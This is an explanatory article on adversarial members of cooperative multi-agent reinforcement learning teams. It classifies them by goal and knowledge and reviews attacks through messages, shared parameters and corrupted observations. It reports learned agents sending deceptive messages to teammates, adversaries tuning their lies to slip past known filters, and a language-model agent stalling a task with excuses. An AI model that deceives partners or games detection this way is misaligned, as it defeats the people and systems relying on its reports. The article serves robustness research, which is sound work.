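# Types of adversarial agent in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: faulty, self-interested, disruptive, malicious and omniscient

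## How a cooperative team learns, and where one bad member can do harm

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act together for a common reward. Engineers have tried it on warehouse robots, traffic signals and power grids. Its standard methods assume that every member of the team functions properly and works for the common reward. An adversarial agent, in the broad sense, is any member that breaks this assumption. It may have broken down, it may pursue its own gain, or it may have been built to make the team fail. Researchers classify these agents by their goals and by what they know about the team. How much harm they can do depends on how the team learned and on what its members pass to one another.

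### The formal model

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot or a traffic light controller. The state is the full condition of the world at one moment. At each step, an agent usually receives only part of this information, called its observation. After the agents act, the world moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action (or a message) based on what it has observed. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Learning means adjusting the policies to increase the expected return.

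The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, n of them.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up the joint action **a**.
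- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take joint action **a**.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive.
- O gives the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

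All agents choose their actions at the same time, each based on its local history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations. The joint policy is therefore a product, π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ). An agent's choice cannot depend on what another agent has seen unless that information reaches it.

The problem is cooperative because all members share a single reward, R. If one member starts to pursue a different goal, the problem becomes what Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a mixed setting, in which agents have varying goals. But the other members still follow the policies they learned for the cooperative problem.

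### How a team trains

Only small problems can be solved exactly, because the worst-case effort grows roughly doubly exponentially. Teams therefore learn approximate policies from sampled experience, most commonly through centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined this popular scheme, and he takes it to cover any use in training of information that the agents will lack later. Training takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to every agent's history and action and often to the true state. Many methods use this information to train a critic, a network that estimates the return, and use its estimates to update each agent's policy. After training, the critic is discarded and each agent acts on its local history alone. Many implementations also use one network for all the agents, which is called parameter sharing.

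*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the central party with a communication network between the agents. Each agent has a private reward, and the common goal is the highest average return over the network. The agents all observe the global state and the joint action, so this is not strictly a Dec-POMDP. Each agent updates its own critic from its own reward, sends the estimate to its neighbours, and merges it with theirs. Over many rounds the critics converge on a shared estimate, which spreads information about the private rewards without any agent disclosing its reward directly. Each agent then uses this estimate to improve its policy. Amato prefers to call this "networked" learning, because ordinary decentralised learners exchange nothing. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies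 the approach to MADDPG, a well-known actor-critic algorithm, by having agents share critic parameters over a network during training.

### Learned messages

Agents with partial views do better if they can tell each other what they see. Designers could fix a protocol by hand, but in much recent work the agents learn one. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, write the process as three functions:

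1. Agent i encodes its observation as a message, mᵢ = enc(oᵢ), and sends it to every agent within range.
2. It aggregates what arrives together with its own observation, fᵢ = agg(oᵢ, {mⱼ}), where j runs over its neighbours.
3. It acts on the result through its policy, pol(fᵢ).

A message here is a list of real numbers with no predefined meaning. When all three functions are differentiable, training can adjust the sender's encoder according to how its messages changed the receivers' actions and the reward that followed. The aggregation step is typically a sum or an average, often inside a graph neural network, where each agent combines only the data its neighbours send.

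Amato notes that when a team has a single reward and communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless, it is optimal for agents to share their observations at every step. The receivers in a well-trained team have therefore encountered almost only truthful messages.

### The coverage task

Much of the work on adversarial members uses a task from *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020). Six agents have to visit all the free cells of a 24 × 24 grid as quickly as possible. Randomly placed obstacles fill 40% of the grid, but every free cell is reachable. At each step an agent moves in one of four directions or waits, and it earns a reward of 1 for moving into a cell no agent has covered. It observes a window centred on itself, which shows nearby obstacles and the cells it has covered itself.

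An agent's window does not show which cells the other five have covered, but the reward depends on that coverage. An agent that works alone will waste moves on cells a teammate has already visited. To avoid this, each agent encodes its window and sends the encoding to neighbours within a fixed distance, and the network can relay information over several hops. Training is centralised, but each agent can run its finished policy locally.

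Each of the six agents in this task receives its own reward, but the learning rule makes them cooperate. It reinforces an agent's action according to the gains of all six, and Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that, under standard conditions, this leads to a local maximum of the team's summed return. If R is the sum of the agents' rewards, the task fits the Dec-POMDP form, with γ = 0.9 and a test horizon of 346 steps, the minimum time a single agent would need to visit every free cell.

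### Four channels of harm

One bad member can hurt the others through its actions, its messages, the parameters it shares in training, and its corrupted observations.

Each agent's actions change the environment in which the others act, and how much this matters depends on the task. In the coverage task, agents can share a cell, so a bad member cannot block anyone, but it can idle or cover cells that a teammate was about to reach. Blumenkamp and Prorok also use a path-planning task in which 16 agents cross a 12 × 12 warehouse layout. Only one agent fits in each cell, so a member that stops in an aisle blocks it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) distinguish between an attacker that alters a sound agent's actions and an adversary whose own ordinary actions steer the environment into situations the team handles badly, although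 the two look alike from outside.

Messages directly affect the receivers' decisions. In the coverage task, a false report that a region is already covered gives the other agents no reason to go there, which leaves its cells to the sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok found that a single self-interested agent learns to send such false messages without any reward for deceiving. Mitchell and colleagues consider only non-cooperative agents that encode messages differently from the team, and exclude agents that report honestly but act against the group. An outsider who intercepts and rewrites a good member's messages can do similar damage, but the sender is not at fault in that case, and Standen and colleagues list it as a separate kind of attack.

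The parameter channel exists only where agents exchange parameters while they learn. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies a networked scheme like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed. After its own learning step, agent i replaces its critic parameters vᵢ with a weighted average Σⱼ c(i, j) vⱼ of its own and its neighbours' parameters, and it averages its estimate of the team's reward in the same way. The adversary skips the averaging, learns only from its own reward and keeps sending out its own values. The learning steps shrink over time while the averaging stays as strong, so the other agents' values drift towards the adversary's, which never adjust to theirs. In the limit, every critic evaluates the adversary's reward, and every agent improves its policy for the adversary's benefit. The proof covers only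 one adversary that sends the same values to all its neighbours, and critics that are linear in their parameters. Even this narrow case refutes Zhang and colleagues' claim that doing without a central controller makes their design robust against malicious attacks, because removing the controller eliminates one obvious target but makes every member a possible point of entry.

Corrupted observations differ from the rest because the member itself may be sound. Its camera fails, or an attacker feeds it false data, and its policy responds correctly to the false input. The wrong observation leads to a wrong action, and the encoder also turns it into a wrong message, so neighbours can receive much the same message as a deceitful sender would have sent.

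Protection on one channel does not reliably carry over to another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams without disturbance on 18 tasks, including robot-hand manipulation, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control. They then ran 82,620 experiments in which they disturbed the observations, the actions or the environment. Teams that held up under disturbed actions did not reliably hold up under disturbed observations. Robustness to a small disturbance of every agent also did not predict robustness to a large disturbance of a single agent, the case closest to one bad member. The study did not disturb messages or shared parameters, so how those channels relate to the others remains open.

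### During training or after deployment

The parameter attack happens during training. It changes the policies themselves, so the damage remains after the attacker has left. An execution-time attack targets a team whose policies no longer change, and works through actions, messages or observations. Standen and colleagues survey only execution-time attacks, so shared parameters are not among their attack vectors.

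An attack counts as training-time or execution-time depending on whether the team is still learning, even if the adversary is learning too. Blumenkamp and Prorok train a cooperative coverage team for 20 million steps, freeze its policies, replace one member, and let the replacement learn for another 40 million steps. This is an execution-time attack, and it is hard for the team to withstand because the replacement can practise at length against partners that never adjust.

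### Why reliable partners make a fragile team

To any one agent, teammates with fixed policies are part of the environment. If agent i takes action aᵢ in state s, the probability of moving to state s′ is the sum, over every combination of actions the other agents might take, of the probability of that combination times T(s, **a**, s′). Replacing one teammate's policy changes these probabilities, even though T stays the same. Agent i's policy suited the old probabilities, but its training did not prepare it for the new ones, and it has no built-in way to detect the change.

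The same holds for messages. Every message during training came from a working encoder, so an aggregation step that judged whether senders were truthful would have performed no better. Mitchell and colleagues call policies and protocols optimised for coordination "inherently fragile" to unexpected behaviour from any one agent, unless they are designed to be robust. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) adds that when agents have partial views and their behaviour is coupled, small mismatches can cascade into coordination failures.

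Some recent work suggests that this reliance goes deeper, because agents that train together may settle on conventions, or fixed patterns of joint behaviour, and stop attending to much of what they observe. Earlier studies cited in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that such conventions can break down with unfamiliar partners. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) points out that a team that relies on conventions may tolerate sensor noise, because it hardly uses its sensors, and still fail when another agent behaves differently. If that is right, a team could pass a test with noisy observations even though one bad member would make it fail.

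There is less direct evidence on changed teammates than on other changes. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that teams trained against one opponent in a simulated combat game did very well against it but collapsed against opponents with unfamiliar strategies. That study changed the opponents rather than the teammates, but the mechanism looks the same, since training reinforced the patterns that suited the behaviour the team encountered. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) attributes teams' vulnerability to malfunctioning agents to the use of centralised training with decentralised execution. That seems too narrow, because the networked teams of Figura and colleagues are not trained centrally and are just as vulnerable. A likelier cause is the assumption, common to both schemes, that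 partners will behave as they should. Consistent with this, the coverage team recovers most of its loss once it can resume training with the intruder present.

Training the team to cooperate better is only a partial remedy. Li and colleagues found that the teams that cooperated best also coped best with mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances grew. Parameter sharing, a standard aid to cooperation, tended to lower robustness across their tasks. They suggest that it leads each agent to assume that all the others share its policy, which is false when the team has a bad member.

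## Sorting adversaries by what they want and what they know

A faulty agent, a selfish one and a saboteur can all send the same false message, so sorting agents by behaviour alone would not distinguish them. It is better to sort them by what they maximise and what they know about the team and its defences. An agent's goal determines which harm it will choose, and its knowledge determines how much of that harm it can cause despite the defences.

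Both questions are standard in computer security, where researchers state their assumptions about an adversary in a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines its threat model by knowledge, capability and objective. Capability covers the channels an adversary can reach and the number of agents it controls. It limits the damage an adversary can do, but it is a poor basis for naming types because a self-interested agent remains self-interested whether it works through messages or actions.

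### Goals as weights on two returns

In the coverage task each agent earns its own reward, so one can separate what an agent gains for itself from what its teammates gain. Write its goal as

J = a × (own return) + b × (the others' return),

where the others' return is the sum over all other members, and both returns count the rewards of the original task. Three types then correspond to pairs of weights:

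- A cooperative agent has a = b = 1 and maximises the team's summed return.
- A self-interested agent has a = 1 and b = 0. It gives no weight to the others, for good or ill.
- A malicious agent has a negative b. In the pure case, which is what "malicious" means from here on, a = b = −1, and the agent minimises the return of the whole team, itself included.

The formula is only a device for comparing types, and the papers on adversarial team members define their agents in other ways. Psychologists use a similar formula to describe people's social value orientation, the weights they put on their own payoff and on someone else's. In *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), which credits work by Messick and McClintock from 1968, weights of 1 and 0 make an individualist, 0 and −1 a sadist, and equal weights a cooperator. Doubling both weights changes no decision, so an angle is enough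 to describe the orientation, with 45° for equal weights. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each artificial agent a single altruism level. At 1 the agent values its own and the others' welfare equally, at 0 it ignores the others, and at −1 it values harm to them as much as its own welfare. An agent at −1 still wants its own gain, so it is not the purely malicious agent defined above.

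The weights vary continuously, so the named types are points on a continuum. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models the adversary as one of a continuum of types with different objectives.

The formula applies only when agents have individual rewards. If a team has one joint reward, as in a strict Dec-POMDP, an agent that maximises its own return also maximises the team's, so it cannot be self-interested unless its reward differs from the team's. For the same reason, Standen and colleagues hold that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent an adversary. They instead use the partially observable stochastic game, which replaces the single reward R with a separate reward function Rᵢ for each agent.

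### What the weights leave out

A faulty agent does not maximise anything, so no pair of weights describes it. Even a = b = 0 fails, because an agent with those weights is indifferent between all outcomes. Every behaviour is then optimal for it, so the formula cannot be used to predict its behaviour.

A disruptive agent has a goal that neither return measures. *AdverSAR* (2022), a study of simulated search and rescue, rewards its adversarial agents for delaying the team's search for missing assets, but not for locating any. Delay usually lowers the team's return too, because later rewards are discounted, but the action that causes the longest delay may not be the one that lowers that return most. One could add a third term for delay, but agents rewarded for blocking aisles or draining batteries would each need another term, so it is simpler to treat disruption as a separate kind of goal.

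The formula also gives all teammates the same weight. Modelling two accomplices who favour each other and exploit the rest would require a separate weight for each teammate. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* has the same limitation because it assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone.

### Degrees of knowledge

Mitchell and colleagues provide the most useful scale for what an adversary knows. A naive agent knows the team's encoder and policy, and how the team aggregates ordinary messages, but is unaware of any defence. A cautious agent also knows that the team may be able to detect manipulation, though not how, so it keeps its messages within the range that cooperative agents normally send. An omniscient agent knows the team's communication and detection strategies perfectly and optimises directly against them.

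Omniscience in this sense means knowing about the team rather than the world. The adversaries in *AdverSAR*'s search task know where every missing asset is, but they cannot infer from this how their teammates will treat a suspicious message. The term "white-box", common in the security literature, can blur this distinction. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it means that the adversary has access to both the global state and its victims' algorithms.

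An adversary's place on the scale also depends on the defence it faces. Mitchell and colleagues note that if the team has no filter, the omniscient agent is the same as the naive one, because there is nothing more to know. When they compared two filters, they used the same agent as the omniscient adversary for the simpler filter and the cautious adversary for the more elaborate one.

An adversary with any goal can have any degree of knowledge, and Mitchell and colleagues tested more than one combination. In their image-classification experiment, the adversary pursued the negation of the team's objective. In their coverage experiment, it was "simply self-interested", and they ran it as both a naive and an omniscient agent. In both experiments, their filter worked much less well against the omniscient version. An agent can therefore be both self-interested and omniscient, so "omniscient" does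 not describe a more hostile goal than "malicious".

### One choice of message, four goals

An invented example shows how goal and knowledge combine. One member of a coverage team must send the others one of five messages. It can report honestly, slightly exaggerate the ground it has covered, or falsely claim a large region. It can also raise a false alarm that makes the others stop and check, or send them to ground the team has already covered.

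| Message | Own cells | Others' cells | Team total | Steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Slight exaggeration | 13 | 44 | 57 | 2 |
| Large false claim | 18 | 36 | 54 | 5 |
| False alarm | 6 | 38 | 44 | 12 |
| Directions over covered ground | 2 | 20 | 22 | 8 |

The cooperative agent wants the highest total and reports honestly. The self-interested agent makes the large false claim, which brings it 18 cells. A disruptive agent that earns its reward from delay raises the false alarm. The malicious agent sends the others over ground already covered, which cuts the total to 22, and accepts a drop in its own count from 10 cells to 2. Disruption and malice need separate names because the false alarm causes more delay than the malicious agent's directions but only about two fifths of the loss.

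Even here, an agent's message is only a rough guide to its goal. If a = 1, the honest report is best when b is above 4/7, or about 0.57. When b is between −1 and 4/7, the large false claim is best, and below −1 it is best to send the others over covered ground. An agent that values its teammates' cells half as much as its own therefore still lies, and a mildly spiteful agent, with b = −0.5, tells the same lie as one that is indifferent to the others.

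Suppose the team now installs a filter that ignores every message except the honest report and the slight exaggeration. An ignored message leaves 10 cells for the sender, 48 for the others and no delay. The team loses a little because it has no report. The next table shows what each agent sends and how well it meets its own goal.

| Goal | No filter | Filter, agent unaware of it | Filter, agent knows it |
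|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Honest report: total 60 | Honest report: total 60 | Honest report: total 60 |
| Self-interested | Large false claim: own 18 | Same message, ignored: own 10 | Slight exaggeration: own 13 |
| Disruptive | False alarm: delay 12 | Same message, ignored: delay 0 | Slight exaggeration: delay 2 |
| Malicious | Covered ground: total 22 | Same message, ignored: total 58 | Slight exaggeration: total 57 |

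All three adversaries that know the filter choose the slight exaggeration, so the team can no longer infer the adversary's goal from the message. A faulty encoder could also produce the same message by accident. This ambiguity matters less because the filter has removed most of the harm, raising the worst total from 22 to 57. But a defence that chooses its response by first identifying the adversary's goal could not use the message to do so.

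The agents behave alike because only one lie gets past the filter. If the filter also let the false alarm through, the disruptive and malicious agents would both raise it, while the self-interested agent would keep exaggerating. How much we can infer about an agent's goal from its behaviour therefore depends on the defence as well as on the agent.

### Where published labels clash

Authors use the same words for different things, partly because some start from different questions. Mitchell and colleagues present their taxonomy as based on knowledge, with four classes: faulty, naive, cautious and omniscient. But they define the faulty agent by its lack of a goal, which is about what it maximises, so only the other three classes are about knowledge.

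Figura and colleagues call their agent both "malicious" and "adversarial", but its objective is the discounted sum of its own rewards, so by the weights above it is self-interested. They add that the adversary can alter its own rewards to encourage malicious behaviour, so the formula has to count the original task's rewards. Otherwise, an agent that rewarded itself for every cell its teammates miss would still be maximising "its own return", and the formula could not distinguish malice from self-interest. Blumenkamp and Prorok are more careful with these terms, writing that self-interested agents with manipulative messages "need not be adversarial by design".

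The meaning of "faulty" varies even more. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a learned component decides when an agent malfunctions and which one, and an adversary controls the resulting behaviour, which may be random or the worst possible. Training against the worst case makes sense because a team that withstands well-aimed breakdowns should also withstand accidental ones. But an agent that behaves in the worst possible way acts like a deliberate attacker, so "faulty" describes the assumed cause of its behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

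Recent work on teams of language models still uses "faulty" in different senses. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents that are incompetent, temporarily unavailable, misconfigured, compromised or malicious. One of its faulty agents deliberately stalls the scheduling of a meeting by answering promptly with excuses, and often gets the meeting deferred beyond the requested week. That agent is disruptive in the terms used here. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of errors or limited ability, and they count as honest. Adversarial agents depart from the protocol, so a saboteur, which Chugh and colleagues would call faulty, could not be faulty under this definition.

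*A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2023) defines adversaries by their effects instead of their goals. It gives every agent a measure of its needs, from safety and energy up to teamwork and learning. A second agent is an adversary to the first if the first agent's needs rise when the second is present. By this definition, even an obstacle is an unintentional adversary, because a robot spends energy avoiding it. This broad definition suits a robot planning its route, which must get around rocks and enemies alike, but it does not capture that an enemy, unlike a rock, will adapt to the new route.

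In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička also look at effects, but compare the damage with the actor's own gain. A self-interested action maximises the actor's utility. An adversarial action greatly reduces the summed utility of all agents while bringing the actor a loss or only a small gain. It is rationally adversarial if it is also the actor's best option, and irrationally adversarial otherwise. An agent becomes adversarial once it performs one adversarial action.

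Under this definition, the directions over covered ground in the coverage example are irrationally adversarial, because they destroy 38 cells and the sender loses 8 of its own. With the large false claim, the team loses 6 cells in total and the sender gains 8, so the claim is self-interested but hardly adversarial. When the filter is in place, however, the malicious agent sends the slight exaggeration, and the team loses 3 cells while the sender gains 3. Few would call that a great reduction in welfare, so the malicious agent would not count as adversarial at all while the filter is in place. Definitions by effect have the advantage that teammates can sometimes measure an effect, whereas they can only infer a goal. But these definitions classify only what an agent has done so far, and it may behave differently if the defences change.

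### Byzantine, altruistic and rational

Distributed systems, in which many machines run a shared service, posed a similar problem. Computer scientists traditionally divided the machines into correct and faulty ones, and called a machine "Byzantine" if it might deviate from the protocol in any way. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that this division fails when the machines belong to different owners, such as students in a dormitory who back up one another's files. The Byzantine model treats every deviation as a fault and needs an upper limit on the number of faults, which nobody can guarantee when every owner might profit from cheating.

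Their alternative, the BAR model, has three classes:

- Byzantine nodes deviate arbitrarily, for any reason. They may be broken or compromised, or they may pursue an unknown utility function, for instance one that places value on harm.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly, even when it would pay them to deviate.
- Rational nodes maximise a known utility function, which includes costs such as bandwidth and storage, and deviate only if they gain by it.

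Rational nodes correspond closely to self-interested agents. Altruistic nodes correspond to cooperative agents, although Aiyer and colleagues define them by whether they follow a protocol, not by whether they value the others' return. The Byzantine class combines faulty, disruptive and malicious agents.

The merger makes sense because the model sorts nodes by what a designer can do about them. Rational nodes respond to incentives, so a protocol can tolerate any number of them if honesty is in their interest. The backup service, for example, imposes extra work on nodes that reply late. Nothing similar works reliably on Byzantine nodes, so the service assumes that they make up at most (n − 2)/3 of its n nodes. The coverage example shows the same difference. Suppose the team could detect every false message and penalize the sender nine cells. The self-interested agent would get 9 cells for the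 large claim, 4 for the exaggeration and 10 for honesty, so it would report honestly. The penalty would not change a faulty agent's behavior, and it would encourage the purely malicious agent, which counts its own losses as success.

This reasoning only partly carries over to learned teams. A rational node works out what benefits it and adjusts, but an agent with a fixed policy will keep lying after a fine is introduced, because the fine was not part of its training. By the BAR definition, such an agent no longer behaves rationally, even though its training objective was purely selfish.

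Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures what the attacker knows, whereas in Aiyer and colleagues' scheme a node's class depends on what the defender knows. A node counts as rational only if the designers know its utility function, so a selfish agent with an unknown reward is Byzantine. Instead of grading the attacker's knowledge, Aiyer and colleagues assume a strong adversary that can coordinate the Byzantine nodes in any way. They also count rational nodes that collude as Byzantine, so the class covers accomplices, which a single weight on "the others" cannot describe. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later uses "Byzantine" in a similarly broad sense for learned teams, applying it to arbitrary, worst-case actions that result from either malfunction or attack.

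### Classifying attacks instead of agents

Standen and colleagues classify attacks, rather than agents, by three properties. The vector is the means of attack, such as altered observations or malicious messages. The attacker's information is white-box, black-box or none. The objective may be simply to change the victim's behaviour (untargeted), to induce a specific action, to steer the victim towards a specific state, or to alter rewards. Information and objective correspond fairly well to what an adversary knows and what it wants, but the reward-based category combines self-interested attackers, which maximise their own reward, with malicious ones, which minimise the victim's.

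That grouping does not fit well with their own definition of an attack as an intentional manipulation meant to reduce the target's performance. They remark that the agent of Blumenkamp and Prorok mainly pursues its own reward and harms the team only as a secondary effect, yet they include it. This is acceptable in a survey of attacks, since the victim suffers either way. The difference matters to a designer, because changing the rewards may stop a self-interested agent from harming the team but will not stop a malicious one.

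They also propose two frameworks that extend the partially observable stochastic game. One adds a function vᵢ that alters what agent i observes, and the other adds a function that alters the action it takes. Both include a tempo Θᵢ, which determines the states in which the attack occurs, and a limit Δᵢ on the size of the change. The observation framework also has a scope Σᵢ, which specifies the parts of the observation to alter. The reward functions Rᵢ can express an adversary's goal, and the new elements describe its means in more detail than the two questions do. Neither framework represents what the attacker knows about the defence, so a naive and an omniscient attacker with the same goal and powers would have the same formal description and would differ only in the attack they find.

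### A compromised agent whose owner thinks it loyal

An intruder may take over one robot in a warehouse fleet without the operator noticing. The operator's belief that the robot is still cooperative doesn't determine what the robot wants or what it knows. If the intruder has replaced the robot's policy, the robot has whatever goal the new policy serves, and it is malicious if that policy minimises the fleet's return. It may also be well informed. In the teams that Mitchell and colleagues study, the cooperative agents all share the same encoder, aggregation step and policy, and the filter is part of the aggregation step. Anyone who copies one robot's software therefore obtains the filter that the other robots use, and with it much of the knowledge an omniscient adversary would have. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) assumes that a compromised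 member of a language-model team has only black-box knowledge. That may be realistic where the members run on different models, but it seems to underestimate the adversary in a fleet of identical robots.

Corrupted observations are harder to classify because they leave the agent's policy unchanged. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary changes a compromised agent's sensor data by a limited amount, comparable to a sensor error. The agent's weights remain a = b = 1, and the malicious party is an intruder from outside the team. The classification gives a sensible answer only when applied to the intruder and the agent separately. Doing so shows that the right repair is to secure the sensor feed and keep the agent.

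Chugh and colleagues found the reverse situation, in which the agent is sound but its owner is disloyal. The language models in their experiments refused direct requests to lie, but a malicious owner could present false information to its agent as fact, and the agent passed it on. Agents that received these claims treated them as reason enough to change earlier commitments, sometimes while recognising that nobody had verified them.

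Teammates usually cannot tell these cases apart, because they see only the message and the name of a trusted sender. For this reason, Standen and colleagues expect defences to work less well against altered messages than against an adversary's own messages. Trust depends on what the team believes, so it needs a separate entry in the threat model. The survey of language-model agents provides one by recording the attacker's position, here a "semi-trusted" peer. The survey also notes that a compromise can develop gradually and that the number of compromised agents can change while the system is running. A cooperative robot may therefore become malicious while keeping the same name and credentials.

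## Faulty agents and faulty sensors

A broken rangefinder and an intruder can feed a robot the same false distance, but a defence that works against the rangefinder may fail against the intruder. A faulty sensor is a source of wrong readings with three properties:

- Its errors serve no goal. They come from dirt, wear, interference or a software bug.
- Nothing steers its errors towards the states where they hurt most. A camera may fail in low sun, and low sun may happen to fall on the busiest junction. The errors then depend on the state, but the bad timing is a coincidence.
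- Its errors do not change when the team adds a defence. A filter that catches 95% of them in testing should go on catching about 95%, as long as the hardware and the surroundings stay the same.

Designers can treat a faulty sensor as part of the environment. In a Dec-POMDP, the function O gives the probability of each observation, so designers can include a known pattern of sensor error in O and train the team with it. If a fault lasts, as when a camera freezes, the state must also record it. An adversary does not fit into O, because O is fixed and the adversary's errors depend on the team's policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) argues for adding explicit adversaries to the model partly because fixed observation probabilities cannot represent the worst case.

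### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose n robots measure the same distance. Each reading has a bias b and a random error with variance σ², and the random errors of any two robots have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the last term shrinks as the team grows. The table gives invented figures for robots that measure a true distance of 10 metres. The errors are root mean squares, in metres.

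| Fault | One reading | Average of 9 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Constant bias of 0.5, the same in every robot | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated noise, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| One sensor stuck at zero, the rest exact | 10.00 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

Averaging readings reduces the error from independent noise but not the error from a bias that all the robots share. Calibrating against a known distance will remove that bias. If each robot has its own bias, and the biases are as often positive as negative, averaging across robots reduces the error as it does for noise, but averaging one robot's readings over time does not.

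A stuck sensor has little effect in the last column only because the other 99 sensors work. If one in every nine sensors sticks, the average is off by 1.11 metres regardless of fleet size. The median, or an average that drops the extreme readings, is much less affected.

Correlated failures are the hardest of the four to handle. Fog affects every camera at once, and robots that run the same perception software make the same mistakes. A hundred such robots are therefore barely better than nine, and adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding another robot.

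All this assumes that several agents can see the same thing. In the coverage task, each agent's window shows only the cells it has covered itself, so if one agent's reading is wrong, no teammate has another reading to average with it.

### From a bad reading to a bad agent

A failed sensor can harm other agents even when the agent using it is otherwise sound. In an example from He and colleagues, two agents are heading for separate goals when one misjudges the other's position, takes a straight path that looks safe, and collides with it.

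A faulty agent may have perfect sensors but still act wrongly or send faulty messages. For example, a robot with a jammed wheel can block an aisle. A broken encoder can send neighbouring agents a list of numbers unlike any they received in training. If the network relays messages over several hops, agents that never come near the faulty one may also act on that message. Mitchell and colleagues' class of faulty agents includes those that send such messages.

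An agent can also harm its team by failing completely. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to chase a moving target, with no faults during training. The team completed the task in 87.2% of tests. When one agent failed at the fifth step, unable to move, see or communicate, the rate fell to 38.2%. In one episode, the other two got close to the target, then wandered around the same spot until it escaped. A failed agent can also cut off communication between two others if it was the only agent within range of both.

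### When an adversary writes the errors

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, described an attack that looks like a sensor fault. Their team controlled five units of two types in the combat game StarCraft II, against an enemy with the same line-up. The attacker could alter what one unit observed and nothing else. It worked in two steps:

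1. It used reinforcement learning to find the actions by which that unit would lower the team's reward most, while the other four kept their trained policies.
2. At each moment it used the gradients of the unit's own network to find a change in the observation that would make the network choose the harmful action.

Some harmful actions can be induced only by an implausibly large change to the unit's observation, so the best version of the attack penalised target actions that the unit's network rated far below its highest-rated action. The observation had 96 features, each between −1 and 1, and the changes at each step added up to 8.3 on average. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4.

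The fifth unit seems to the other four to have a bad sensor or a broken controller. It leaves the group, hides until the rest are nearly beaten, and then walks towards the enemy. Unlike a faulty sensor's errors, these errors serve a goal, are chosen to cause harmful actions, and are computed from the gradients of the current network, so an attacker with continued access would compute new ones after any retraining. A threat model has to record both that the error enters through the sensor and that an adversary causes it.

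Because of the third property, engineers may be able to tell the two apart by retraining the unit's network and examining the errors again. Ordinary sensor noise will have the same distribution as before, while the attacker's errors will shift to suit the new network. The test fails if the attacker has lost access to the network, because its errors will still be designed for the old one.

Lin and colleagues also took direct control of the unit and made it act at random, which cut the win rate to 3.4% and the reward to 11.1. The reward fell to 9.4 when a trained adversarial policy controlled the unit, so the random fault did about five sixths as much harm as the deliberate attack, measured by lost reward. The result comes from a single map, where the sides are so even that losing one unit in five may decide a battle. Still, it shows that an agent without any goal can ruin a team, and that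 the size of the damage is a poor basis for inferring malice.

### Redundancy and detection

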